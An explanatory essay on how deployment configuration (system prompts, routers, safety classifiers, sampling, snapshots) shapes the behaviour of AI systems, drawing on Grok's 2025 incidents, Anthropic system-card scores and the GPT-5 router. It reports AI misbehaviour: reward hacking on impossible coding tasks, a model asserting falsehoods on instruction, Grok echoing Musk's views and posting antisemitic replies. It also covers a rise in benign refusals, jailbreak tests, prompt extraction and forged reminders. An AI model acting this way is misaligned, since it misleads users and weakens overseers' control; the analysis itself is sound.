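# Deployment configuration and the alignment of AI systems

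## What surrounds a model when people use it

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a trained language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called *weights*. A server combines the weights with a piece of text to compute a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Configuration* means everything outside the weights that affects an answer, including instructions, routing rules, filters, switches and server settings. The *deployed system* is the combination of weights and configuration that a particular user encounters at a particular time.

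Configuration matters for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because changing it can produce different behavior from the same weights. Companies often change the configuration, but they usually label their published test results by model rather than by configuration.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found that definitions often leave the boundary between a model and a system vague. They searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. On their definition, a system is the model plus other components, including an interface.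 A court in China had to draw the same line when it convicted the developers of the chat app AlienChat over obscene output. It placed the fault in the system they had built, not in the underlying model.

### The path of one request

Suppose a woman opens a chat app and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The order described here is typical, but companies arrange the parts around the model differently, and a long task passes through some of them many times.

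Software first checks her account for her plan, her country, whether an employer manages the account, and, in some products, her likely age. ChatGPT uses signals such as conversation topics and hours of use to infer whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a revised guess can move an account from the adult version to the teen version, which handles some topics with extra care. At this stage, software also applies *feature flags*, switches that turn a change on for some users or requests without a new release. They allow a *staged rollout*, in which a company releases a change to a growing share of users while watching for harm.

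The same model name can refer to different models depending on the user's account. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Sol to paid plans and GPT-6 Luna to free ones, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI's late-November help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, lists an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the free plans. Either the assignment changed within seven weeks or one of the pages was out of date.

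Next, software assembles the text that the model will receive. The woman's question goes near the end, after the *system prompt*, which is text that a company or developer adds to instruct the model. Her personality settings and descriptions of the available tools often come before the question too. Developers train models to rank these layers. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, the order since September 2025 has been Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Root covers the rules that nobody can override in a conversation. A few lines of instructions can change a model's behavior a lot. In 2025, changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led to public scandals.

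A *safety classifier*, a smaller automated system that flags harmful requests or answers, may then check the request. It can trigger a block or a *fallback*, which hands the flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. A question about ibuprofen will normally pass, but one about virus engineering may be flagged. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to send most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Across all topics, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

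The *router* is software that decides which model, or which mode of a model, answers a request. ChatGPT has offered business customers a setting called Auto, which OpenAI says switches between a fast mode (Instant) and a slower one (Thinking). In autumn 2025 OpenAI also used a router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Usage limits can also change which model answers. On the $200 plan, a subscriber who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro continues automatically on GPT-5.6 at medium thinking.

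The request now reaches the *inference server*, which runs the weights. *Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much intermediate work the model does before answering. *Sampling* is the rule by which the server picks a token from the computed probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of server faults in 2025, describes a common version called top-p sampling, in which the server keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws at random from those. *Numerical precision* is the number of bits the hardware uses for each number. Anthropic computed token probabilities in 16 bits on chips whose vector processor works natively in 32, and the mismatch sometimes caused the server to drop the most likely token from consideration.

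*Tools* let the model do more than write. The tools listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include web search, code execution and control of a computer. When the model calls a tool, software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the server. *Memory* stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. If the woman's account holds a note that she has kidney disease, the answer to her question should change, even though her words and the model's weights are the same.

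A classifier may also check the answer before the user reads it, either all at once or piece by piece as the model produces it. Since June 2026, developers who build on OpenAI's models have been able to request harm scores for both the input and the output in a single call, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

### Who can change the parts, and how quickly

*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the producer of an AI model from the provider that sells a product built on it, the deployer that puts the product in front of staff or customers, and the user. Each controls some of the system's configuration, and one firm can fill several of these roles.

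| Part | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks, feature flags | Developer; a business customer's administrator, for that workspace | Flipping a switch |
| System prompt | Developer, in its own apps; business customers, in products they build; users, through personality settings | Editing text |
| Safety classifiers | Developer; a cloud host can add its own | Moving a threshold, or training a small new classifier |
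| Router | Developer; administrators and users, by choosing a model | Editing a rule |
| Reasoning effort, sampling | Developer, for the defaults; business customers and users, within set limits | Changing a setting |
| Precision, hardware | Developer or cloud host | Updating servers |
| Tools, memory | Developer, business customer, user | Connecting or disconnecting something |
| Weights | Developer (anyone, where the weights are downloadable) | More training |

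Several parties can share control over a single part of a deployment. When a Claude classifier declines a request from a developer's program, the program receives an ordinary response with a stop reason of "refusal", as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, and the developer chooses whether to retry on another model. In the Claude apps, according to Anthropic, users of the Fable models can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation. The options also depend on the cloud host. According to *Fallbacks*, in the UK AI Security Institute's guide to the evaluation tool Inspect, Anthropic's server-side fallback works only on Anthropic's own service, and Inspect ignores the setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

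The items in the last row of the table can change much faster than those in the other rows. Between January 10 and February 4, 2026, OpenAI made four rounds of changes to how its GPT-5.2 models ran in ChatGPT. It cut the thinking time, rewrote the default personality in the system prompt, cut the thinking time again, and then restored a longer thinking setting called Extended, which the first change had accidentally lowered. The accident affected answer quality, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it made answers harmful. By comparison, OpenAI released new models on March 5, April 24 and July 9, seven to eleven weeks apart, and each one takes longer to develop than the gap between releases.

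### Snapshots, aliases and surfaces

Developers who want stability ask for a *snapshot*, a fixed version of a model that does not change after release. An *alias* is a model name that can point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to new snapshots on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. Developers cannot tell an alias from a snapshot by name alone. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot.

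A snapshot pins less than one might hope. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID, and adds that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around the model can still change and can produce minor differences in behavior. (It also promises not to update an ID's "configuration", evidently in a narrower sense than the one used here.)

The *surface* is the route by which people reach a model: a chat app, a coding tool, the developer API (the interface through which programs call the model) or a cloud host. The same model name can refer to different configurations on different surfaces. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which sorts post-release changes into model, system and surface layers, found that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Among hosts of the open model gpt-oss-120b, Together AI discloses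 the numerical precision at which it serves the weights, but Groq does not.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the company hosting it. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) reports scores of 26 and 62 for identical weights run on the same 128 office-work tasks at two hosting companies. A later audit found that the lower-scoring host rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks required up to thirteen, and that the other host cut off long answers at 32,768 tokens. These results concern capability and do not show that either host was less safe, but a test reported only under the model's name would have hidden both limits.

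### A notation for the problem

Write *x* for the user's input, including the conversation so far, *w* for the weights and *c* for the configuration. The answer *y* is then a random draw:

*y* ~ P(*y* | *x*; *w*, *c*)

The weights *w* and the configuration *c* together determine the probability of each possible answer to a given input. When a router chooses among several models, *w* stands for all their weights and *c* includes the rule for choosing.

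An evaluation samples at one configuration, call it *c*₀. Suppose it reports H(*w*, *c*₀), the share of answers that graders judge harmful. Users meet a *c* that varies by surface, account and date. If a fraction π(*c*) of requests on a given day runs under configuration *c*, the harmful share that users actually meet, on the same mix of inputs, is

Σ π(*c*) · H(*w*, *c*), summed over all configurations in use.

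Suppose, as a made-up example, that 95% of requests run under the tested configuration, where 0.1% of answers are harmful, and 5% run under another, where 4% are harmful. The overall rate is about 0.3%, three times the published figure. The two figures are sure to agree only if everyone gets *c*₀ or if H barely changes with *c*. Measuring H(*w*, *c*₀) more carefully doesn't show that either condition holds.

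In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same argument, writing behavior as B = f(M, S, C), a function of the model, the software around it and the context of use. They imagine two clinical tools built on identical weights, so testing the weights alone can't distinguish the tools. One answers a question about a drug interaction straight away. The other asks about medical history, current medicines and allergies, and gives no recommendation until it has them.

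That thought experiment shows only that *c* can matter. In the actual experiment, on 180 transcripts, an instruction to help users check the answer raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. So the effect of a configuration depends on the model's weights, and nobody can measure the two separately and add the results.

An outsider also cannot test a bare model, separate from any *c*. Stenstrom and colleagues define what is being tested by eight items, including the model version, host, precision, reasoning effort and tools. They point out that with closed weights an evaluator never controls all of these. Every score for such a model is measured at some *c*, even if the evaluator doesn't record it.

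### Good models, well-behaved systems and safe uses

People call an AI "safe" in at least three senses. They may mean that the model tends to give honest and harmless answers across a wide range of configurations, which is a claim about *w*. They may mean that a system behaves well, which is a claim about *w* and a particular *c*. Or they may mean that a system is safe in a given use, which also depends on who relies on it, what they rely on it for, and who catches the mistakes.

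A model can behave well when the system built on it does not, and a system that works well in general can be unsafe for a particular use. If a restaurant connects an honest model to last year's menu, its website's chatbot may tell a customer with an allergy that the curry contains no nuts. The system has then misinformed the customer, even though the model accurately reported the menu it was given. A homework helper for children may run on a model that would write an explicit story for anyone who asked, behind a filter that stops every such story. That system behaves well as long as the filter stays on. A translation app may be accurate and clearly flag uncertain passages, and still be unsafe for surgical consent forms in a hospital where nobody checks the translations.

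Good components do not guarantee a good system, either. Xia and colleagues give the example of a self-parking car, which needs precise steering and obstacle avoidance as well as a model that recognizes objects. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, gives an example closer to chat products. A router can predict very well which model people will prefer on average and still send the most serious cases down the cheap path, so *RADE* calls for tests of the whole system.

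Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how the first two senses can be hard to tell apart. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic measured a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the weights are the same. That inference is reasonable for the model's disposition, but it is little help in predicting how the Fable 5 system handles a biology question, because another model will probably answer it.

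A *safety claim* is a developer's or evaluator's statement that something is acceptably safe within a stated scope. It remains open whether the evaluations behind such claims account for *c*, and whether the claims should be about the model, the deployed system, or both.

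## System prompts and the behavior they change

A system prompt is written in plain English, and an employee with access can edit it in minutes. Outsiders have unusually good evidence of how such edits change a model's behavior, because xAI blamed Grok's instructions for three public failures in 2025 and Anthropic publishes safety scores with and without its own system prompt.

### How a system prompt acts

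The system prompt, the user's messages and any tool results reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, separated only by special markers. The system prompt normally stays at the front throughout the conversation. When a user types only "hi", the company has written almost all of the text the model receives.

Models learn in training to give the system prompt authority over later text, since nothing in the calculation of the next token ranks the start of the sequence above the rest. Developers train the model on conversations in which the system prompt and the user disagree, and they reward answers that follow whichever party should win. This produces a strong habit, but it can fail in both directions. Users sometimes talk a model out of its instructions, and a model can also be too obedient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model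 was more willing than its recent predecessors to follow system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood to be low in harm.

The habit also depends on the model recognizing who wrote what. Anthropic may send Claude a reminder in the middle of a conversation, for example when a classifier fires. It adds the reminder for long conversations to the end of the user's message, where a user could also type a forged one. Anthropic addresses this with more prompt text. In the English prompt on its Russian-titled page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* ("Claude Fable 5 system prompts", 2026), the company tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions and that it should treat tagged text in the user's turn with caution.

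A single line can go wrong because its author has a particular situation in mind, while the server adds the line to every conversation. Someone who tries a new prompt on ten questions has sampled the answers at ten values of *x*, in the previous section's notation, and users will supply millions of others. The model also picks up more from the wording of an instruction than the rule it states. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes a harmless case. To illustrate a rule against drawing copyrighted characters, Anthropic had put a sample exchange about a child's birthday banner into the Fable 5.1 prompt, with a skateboarding axolotl as the substitute for a famous blue hedgehog. When Willison sent Claude the sample request, he got the same skateboarding axolotl in almost the same words, though Anthropic presumably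 meant the example only to teach the rule.

### Grok in February, May and July 2025

Grok runs in its own app and as a bot on the social network X, where it publicly replies to people's posts. Outsiders can therefore see quickly when the bot's behavior changes, but they have mostly had to rely on xAI's explanation of the cause.

The first incident occurred on the weekend of February 22 and 23, 2025, within days of Grok 3's release. Users turned on the "Think" setting, which displays the model's intermediate reasoning, and asked who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reported that the displayed reasoning referred to explicit instructions not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reproduced the instruction from screenshots posted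 by an X user known as Wyatt Walls: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that users found it among Grok's instructions for search. Walls still got Grok to criticize both men while it was in force.

TechCrunch reproduced the behavior once, and by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture pushed it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). People outside xAI saw the wording and the behavior, but the account of who wrote the line and why comes only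 from xAI, which also did not say when the change began. The change slanted answers about two powerful men, so it was a failure of honesty but did not put users in danger.

In May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it, into replies on unrelated subjects such as enterprise software. The next day, xAI said in a statement printed by VentureBeat that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to xAI, the change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

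xAI did not release the wording, name the person or say when the change ended. Without the wording, nobody outside can tell whether the author wanted the topic in every reply or wrote a narrow instruction that the model applied too widely. Those are different problems. The first is a matter of who has access to the prompt, and better review would address it. The second could slip past an honest reviewer. (Grok itself posted that a "rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, but a chatbot's account of its own maintenance is not evidence.)

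The July incident was a safety failure on any definition. On July 8 the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without being prompted to. xAI explained the cause late on Friday, July 11, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot had activated deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot, which would have been at about 3 p.m. on July 8.

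To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove part of a system and check whether the behavior stops. It blamed three of Grok's instructions. The first was to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led the bot to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

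None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. An instruction to match the tone of the post produces banter on a thread about football, but it can produce extremism on an extremist's thread. Whoever wrote the instruction was probably thinking of something like the football thread. xAI said it had removed the deprecated code and refactored the whole system, and it published the new prompt.

The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can check little of it, and a rival explanation was already circulating. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had edited its public prompt to tell Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to PolitiFact, which cited reporting in The Verge. By the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was reporting complaints about the new instructions. After the Hitler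 posts, people noticed that xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line from GitHub, and many blamed that line for the posts. xAI then blamed other lines. Its revised prompts, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, again contained the "politically incorrect" instruction, now with a requirement for empirical evidence.

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, doubted that a system prompt was the main cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* he argued that a change in training was more likely, and that relying on one prompt line to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He spoke before xAI disclosed the deprecated instructions, so he was judging the published line and not the three that xAI later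 named. The timing now favors xAI's explanation, since an overnight change seems more likely to come from new text than from new weights. But a model with firmer training might have matched the tone of an ugly thread without joining in, so the weights probably contributed along with the prompt.

Only xAI could say how much each contributed, and it published no numbers from its ablations. On July 9, the day after the failure, it replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, so later tests of the bot could not reproduce the combination that had failed.

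### The prompt as a safety repair

A few lines in a system prompt can make up for gaps in a model's training as well as undermine it. In 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap against flattery. Anthropic has measured the effect of this kind of fix.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 9, 2026) reported that the new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement in child safety. Anthropic wrote that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chat service, had largely fixed these problems, and that it was working on them in training for future releases.

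In the relevant test, a Claude model plays a user whose persona, objectives and tactics were written by Anthropic's policy experts, and the model under test responds. A whole conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaved well throughout. Anthropic ran the test through the API without a system prompt, and again with a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt. It did the same in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24. The table gives the percentage of appropriate conversations for five models, with Anthropic's margins of error.

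| Model | Self-harm, no prompt | Self-harm, claude.ai prompt | Child safety, no prompt | Child safety, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58 (±14) | 96 (±6) | 88 (±5) | 96 (±3) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 (±9) | 90 (±9) | 86 (±4) | 99 (±2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63 (±10) | 90 (±6) | 88 (±3) | 96 (±2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 (±10) | 85 (±7) | 89 (±3) | 96 (±2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 (±9) | 82 (±8) | 92 (±3) | 85 (±4) |

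For Fable 5, the share of self-harm conversations that went wrong fell from 42% to 4%. In the notation of the previous section, H(*w*, *c*) differed by a factor of about ten between two values of *c* that Anthropic supports. A simulated user tries to steer the model in these test conversations, so the figures don't estimate how often real conversations fail. The samples also look small. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, each Fable 5 self-harm score is based on about 40 to 50 conversations, but a gap of 38 points is still too large to attribute to chance.

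The exception in the table is Sonnet 4.6, whose child-safety score was lower with the prompt (85%) than without it (92%). The margins of error just touch, so the difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that safety instructions can only help.

Single-message tests would have missed most of these weaknesses, which appeared in longer conversations. On single self-harm messages that posed a potential risk, Fable 5 gave a harmless answer 99.34% of the time without the system prompt and 99.95% with it. On single harmful child-safety requests, it scored 100% with and without the prompt.

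The repair slightly increased refusals of benign requests. Across 16 policy areas, Fable 5 handled 96.94% of harmful single requests harmlessly without the prompt and 98.51% on claude.ai. It refused 0.01% of benign requests without the prompt and 0.49%, or about one in 200, on claude.ai. Most people would accept that tradeoff for a consumer chat app, but it might look worse for a library of medical reference material.

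Neither comparison perfectly isolates the prompt's effect. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active, so these could have contributed to the gain. That seems unlikely, because the new classifiers target other subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, also scored 54% on self-harm with no prompt and no deployment safeguards, close to Fable 5's 58%. The Opus 5 scores exclude the production safeguards, but those without the prompt average runs with thinking on and off, while thinking is always on in claude.ai. Fable 5 had thinking on throughout. Each comparison avoids the other's flaw and both show a large gain, so the prompt probably accounts for most of it.

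The wording of the prompt also addresses problems that reviewers had found. The model had suggested clinically contested substitutes for self-harm, introduced diagnoses that the user had not mentioned, and sometimes validated users' avoidance of professional help. In the Fable 5 prompt of June 9, Anthropic forbids substitutes that rely on physical discomfort or imitate self-harm, forbids naming a diagnosis that the person has not disclosed, and tells Claude not to endorse avoiding future help after a bad experience with care. Reviewers had also objected that the model answered a question about the warning signs of grooming with specific example language. The prompt now restricts such answers to general patterns with at most a few illustrative phrases. In long conversations about election integrity, by contrast, Opus 5 scored 91% both with and without the claude.ai prompt.

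The new lines made the model suggest contested substitutes and use diagnostic labels less often, and they partly corrected its validation of avoiding help. They had less effect on its tendency to validate self-harm as an effective way of coping, which Anthropic left as a consideration for later training. Six weeks later, Opus 5 still suggested contested substitutes and speculated about diagnoses when it ran without a system prompt, and Anthropic again wrote lines against both. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic again credited the claude.ai prompt with better handling of harmful requests.

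Some of these rules arguably belong in the configuration, though they could also be read as a company's attempt to fix with text what it has not managed to train. Developers use the same weights for many purposes, and some of the rules suit a consumer chat app better than they suit other products. For instance, the claude.ai prompt tells Claude not to name methods of self-harm when it discusses safety planning with someone at risk, but a training tool for crisis counselors might need to name them. Validating self-harm as a way of coping, the behavior the prompt was least effective at correcting, is hard to defend in any product.

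### What a developer gets without the prompt

A developer who calls Fable 5 through the API without adding instructions gets the configuration that scored 58%, because the claude.ai prompt does not come with the model. In both cards, Anthropic encourages developers to apply comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress or may include minors or bad actors. In the June card, it also advises developers to limit users' exposure to summaries of the model's reasoning, because in some tests, including a small number on child safety, the summaries showed sensitive text that the final answer correctly withheld.

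Copying the relevant lines from the published prompt is a sensible start, but it does not guarantee the 96%. Suppose a company builds a companion app and tells the model to be playful, always agree and mirror the user's mood. Anthropic has not published a score for its safety lines combined with those instructions. The July incident with Grok is a warning about this sort of instruction, since telling a model to mirror the user's mood may conflict with telling it not to validate despair. The companion app is a third configuration, and the developer would have to run long test conversations to know how it behaves.

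Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that the company ran its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. That makes sense for a claim about the weights, but someone who wants to know how claude.ai responds to a friend in crisis needs the results with the prompt. By June 2026, Anthropic was publishing both sets of results.

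### Holding the weights fixed

A test of reward hacking gives a simpler comparison, since the model stays the same and only the instruction changes. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, coding problems that were impossible to solve, and counted how often it hacked with no special instruction and with a prompt against hacking. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for that model, the prompt reduced the rate by nearly half, from 37.5% to 20.0%. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, it reduced the rate by only a sixth, from 45.0% to 37.5%.

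All four rates are multiples of 2.5 percentage points, as 40 attempts per rate would produce. If the samples were that small, the drop for Opus 4.6 is a difference of only three attempts and could easily be chance.

The difference between the two models fits Vishwarupe and colleagues' finding that the same instruction can help one model a great deal without measurably helping another. A prompt that fixed one model's behavior therefore can't be relied on to fix the next model's. Anthropic reruns its tests with each release, but a developer whose model alias moves to a new snapshot may not retest a safety prompt that worked on the old one.

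Almost all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the model, wrote the prompts, designed most of the tests and used Claude models to simulate the users. The core prompt is public, so an outside group could repeat the comparison through the API, but it would need its own test conversations.

### What published prompts let outsiders check

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their frontier systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none. In April 2026, Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, so either xAI had stopped publishing its prompts or Willison did not count it.

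xAI's repository did allow some real checking. Reporters and users could read the edits of early July 2025 for themselves. Later that month xAI found that Grok 4, when someone asked for its opinion, would search for what Musk or the company had said on the subject and align itself with that. Willison (2025) could point to the exact public change with which xAI responded, a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

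But when Willison searched the repository's history for the "tell it like it is" line that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts, he did not find it, as he reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically on deployment. Automatic publishing might still have missed the July lines, which entered through code upstream of the bot. To catch them, it would have to record the full text that reaches the model, after all the software has added its pieces. In February, users had found the offending instruction by getting Grok to reveal it, a messier method but one that draws on the running system rather than a copy.

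Anthropic's archive lets outsiders follow changes to its system prompts since July 2024. When Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, an automated summary flagged that Anthropic had dropped explicit rules against fostering dependence, such as the rule against inviting a user to keep talking. These rules are relevant to safety, and nobody would have known from the product's name that they had been removed. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic had trained the same restraint into the new weights or had decided to do without it.

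The archive also has gaps. It covers the Claude website and mobile apps but not Claude Code, the company's coding tool, or Cowork, its agent for office work. Willison noticed that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending an abusive conversation although the published prompt no longer mentioned them. According to Claude, the rules came from one of several blocks that software adds depending on which features are on, and Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remain unpublished. The Fable 5 prompt also lists six of the mid-conversation reminders by name without giving their wording.

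Even a complete and accurate copy of a system prompt would mainly help readers spot lines that look wrong. Anyone could see the problem with an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, but the lines that xAI blamed for what happened in July read like ordinary advice on tone, and a careful reader could have approved them. Catching that kind of mistake takes tests, so the most useful thing to publish is a prompt together with the model's scores under it. Anthropic comes close, but its prompts and scores do not stay matched. It described the June results for Fable 5 as a snapshot from early that month, and the text in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated November 9, more than three months after the card that reports the scores for Opus 5.

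## Routers that decide which model answers

Unlike a system prompt, which changes the text a model receives, a router can change which model answers, even mid-conversation, while the product name stays the same. OpenAI put a router at the center of ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. By late 2026 the company had removed most of the automatic switching between fast and slow answers, but ChatGPT still switches models for safety reasons.

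### How the GPT-5 router worked

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model (gpt-5-main), a reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking), and a router that chose which of the two answered each message. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and any explicit wish for more thought, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

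A simple router scores each message by how much it would gain from reasoning, and sends it to the reasoning model if the score is above a threshold. The *decision boundary* separates these messages from the ones that go to the fast model. A question about the capital of Australia falls well on the fast model's side and a request to check a proof falls well on the reasoning model's side, but a question about whether a child's fever needs a doctor tonight could fall on either. Lowering the threshold sends more of these borderline messages to the reasoning model, which takes longer and costs more.

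OpenAI kept training the router after release, using records of when people switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The boundary between requests sent to one model and those sent to the other could therefore move from week to week while both models' weights stayed fixed. None of these signals directly measures harm, and a short, plainly worded request for something dangerous may look easy to answer. *RADE*'s warning about routers that send serious cases to the cheaper model is therefore relevant here.

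The card lists six variants: the two main models, their mini versions, an even smaller "nano" model for developers, and gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs the reasoning model with extra parallel computation. Developers could call the reasoning models without going through the router. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model family, argues that OpenAI's presentation made the meaning of "model" unclear by including routing and safety mechanisms in what the public regards as the model.

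OpenAI nevertheless tested the variants separately for safety. In one test, it added known *jailbreaks* (text meant to get around a model's refusals) to requests for forbidden content, and automated graders checked the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, converted from the card's safety scores.

| Type of request | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit advice, nonviolent crime | 6.6 | 0.5 |
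| Violence | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Sexual content | 3.3 | 0.5 |

These percentages come from attacks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But the first row shows a thirteenfold gap between two models that ChatGPT offered under one name, and OpenAI's table has no column for the system with its router. The reasoning model was not lower-risk in every respect, because OpenAI decided to treat it as highly capable in biology and chemistry, a decision that activated additional safeguards.

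The capability scores have a similar problem. OpenAI measured its launch results at high reasoning effort, which *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Those results don't apply to questions that the router sent to the fast model.

### The launch failure of August 2025

Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in math and geography. On August 8, the day after the release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, some queries had not reached the reasoning model as they should have.

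According to Altman, a fault in the router made the product worse while the models behind it stayed the same. A user who saw a wrong answer could not tell whether GPT-5 was weak or the router had sent the question to the wrong model.

The volume of complaints is a poor measure of the fault, though, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. It had withdrawn its older models from ChatGPT without a transition period, so existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5, and that alone angered many people. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Some critics were disappointed with GPT-5 even when it worked. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, said in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Altman did not say how many requests the fault had affected.

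The outage lowered answer quality, but none of these accounts reports that it caused a harmful answer, so the evidence does not establish a safety failure. The jailbreak results give a reason to suspect that losing access to the reasoning model could also have weakened refusals, but Altman's explanation did not address that.

OpenAI adjusted the decision boundary and, within days, gave users a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routing, told Goldman that making it work well is "very nontrivial". Robert Nishihara of the AI company Anyscale said an advantage of such systems is that a company can upgrade one piece at a time. However, each upgrade makes earlier tests of the whole system less informative.

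### Safety routing and the objections to it

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced a different use for the router. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better in its tests.

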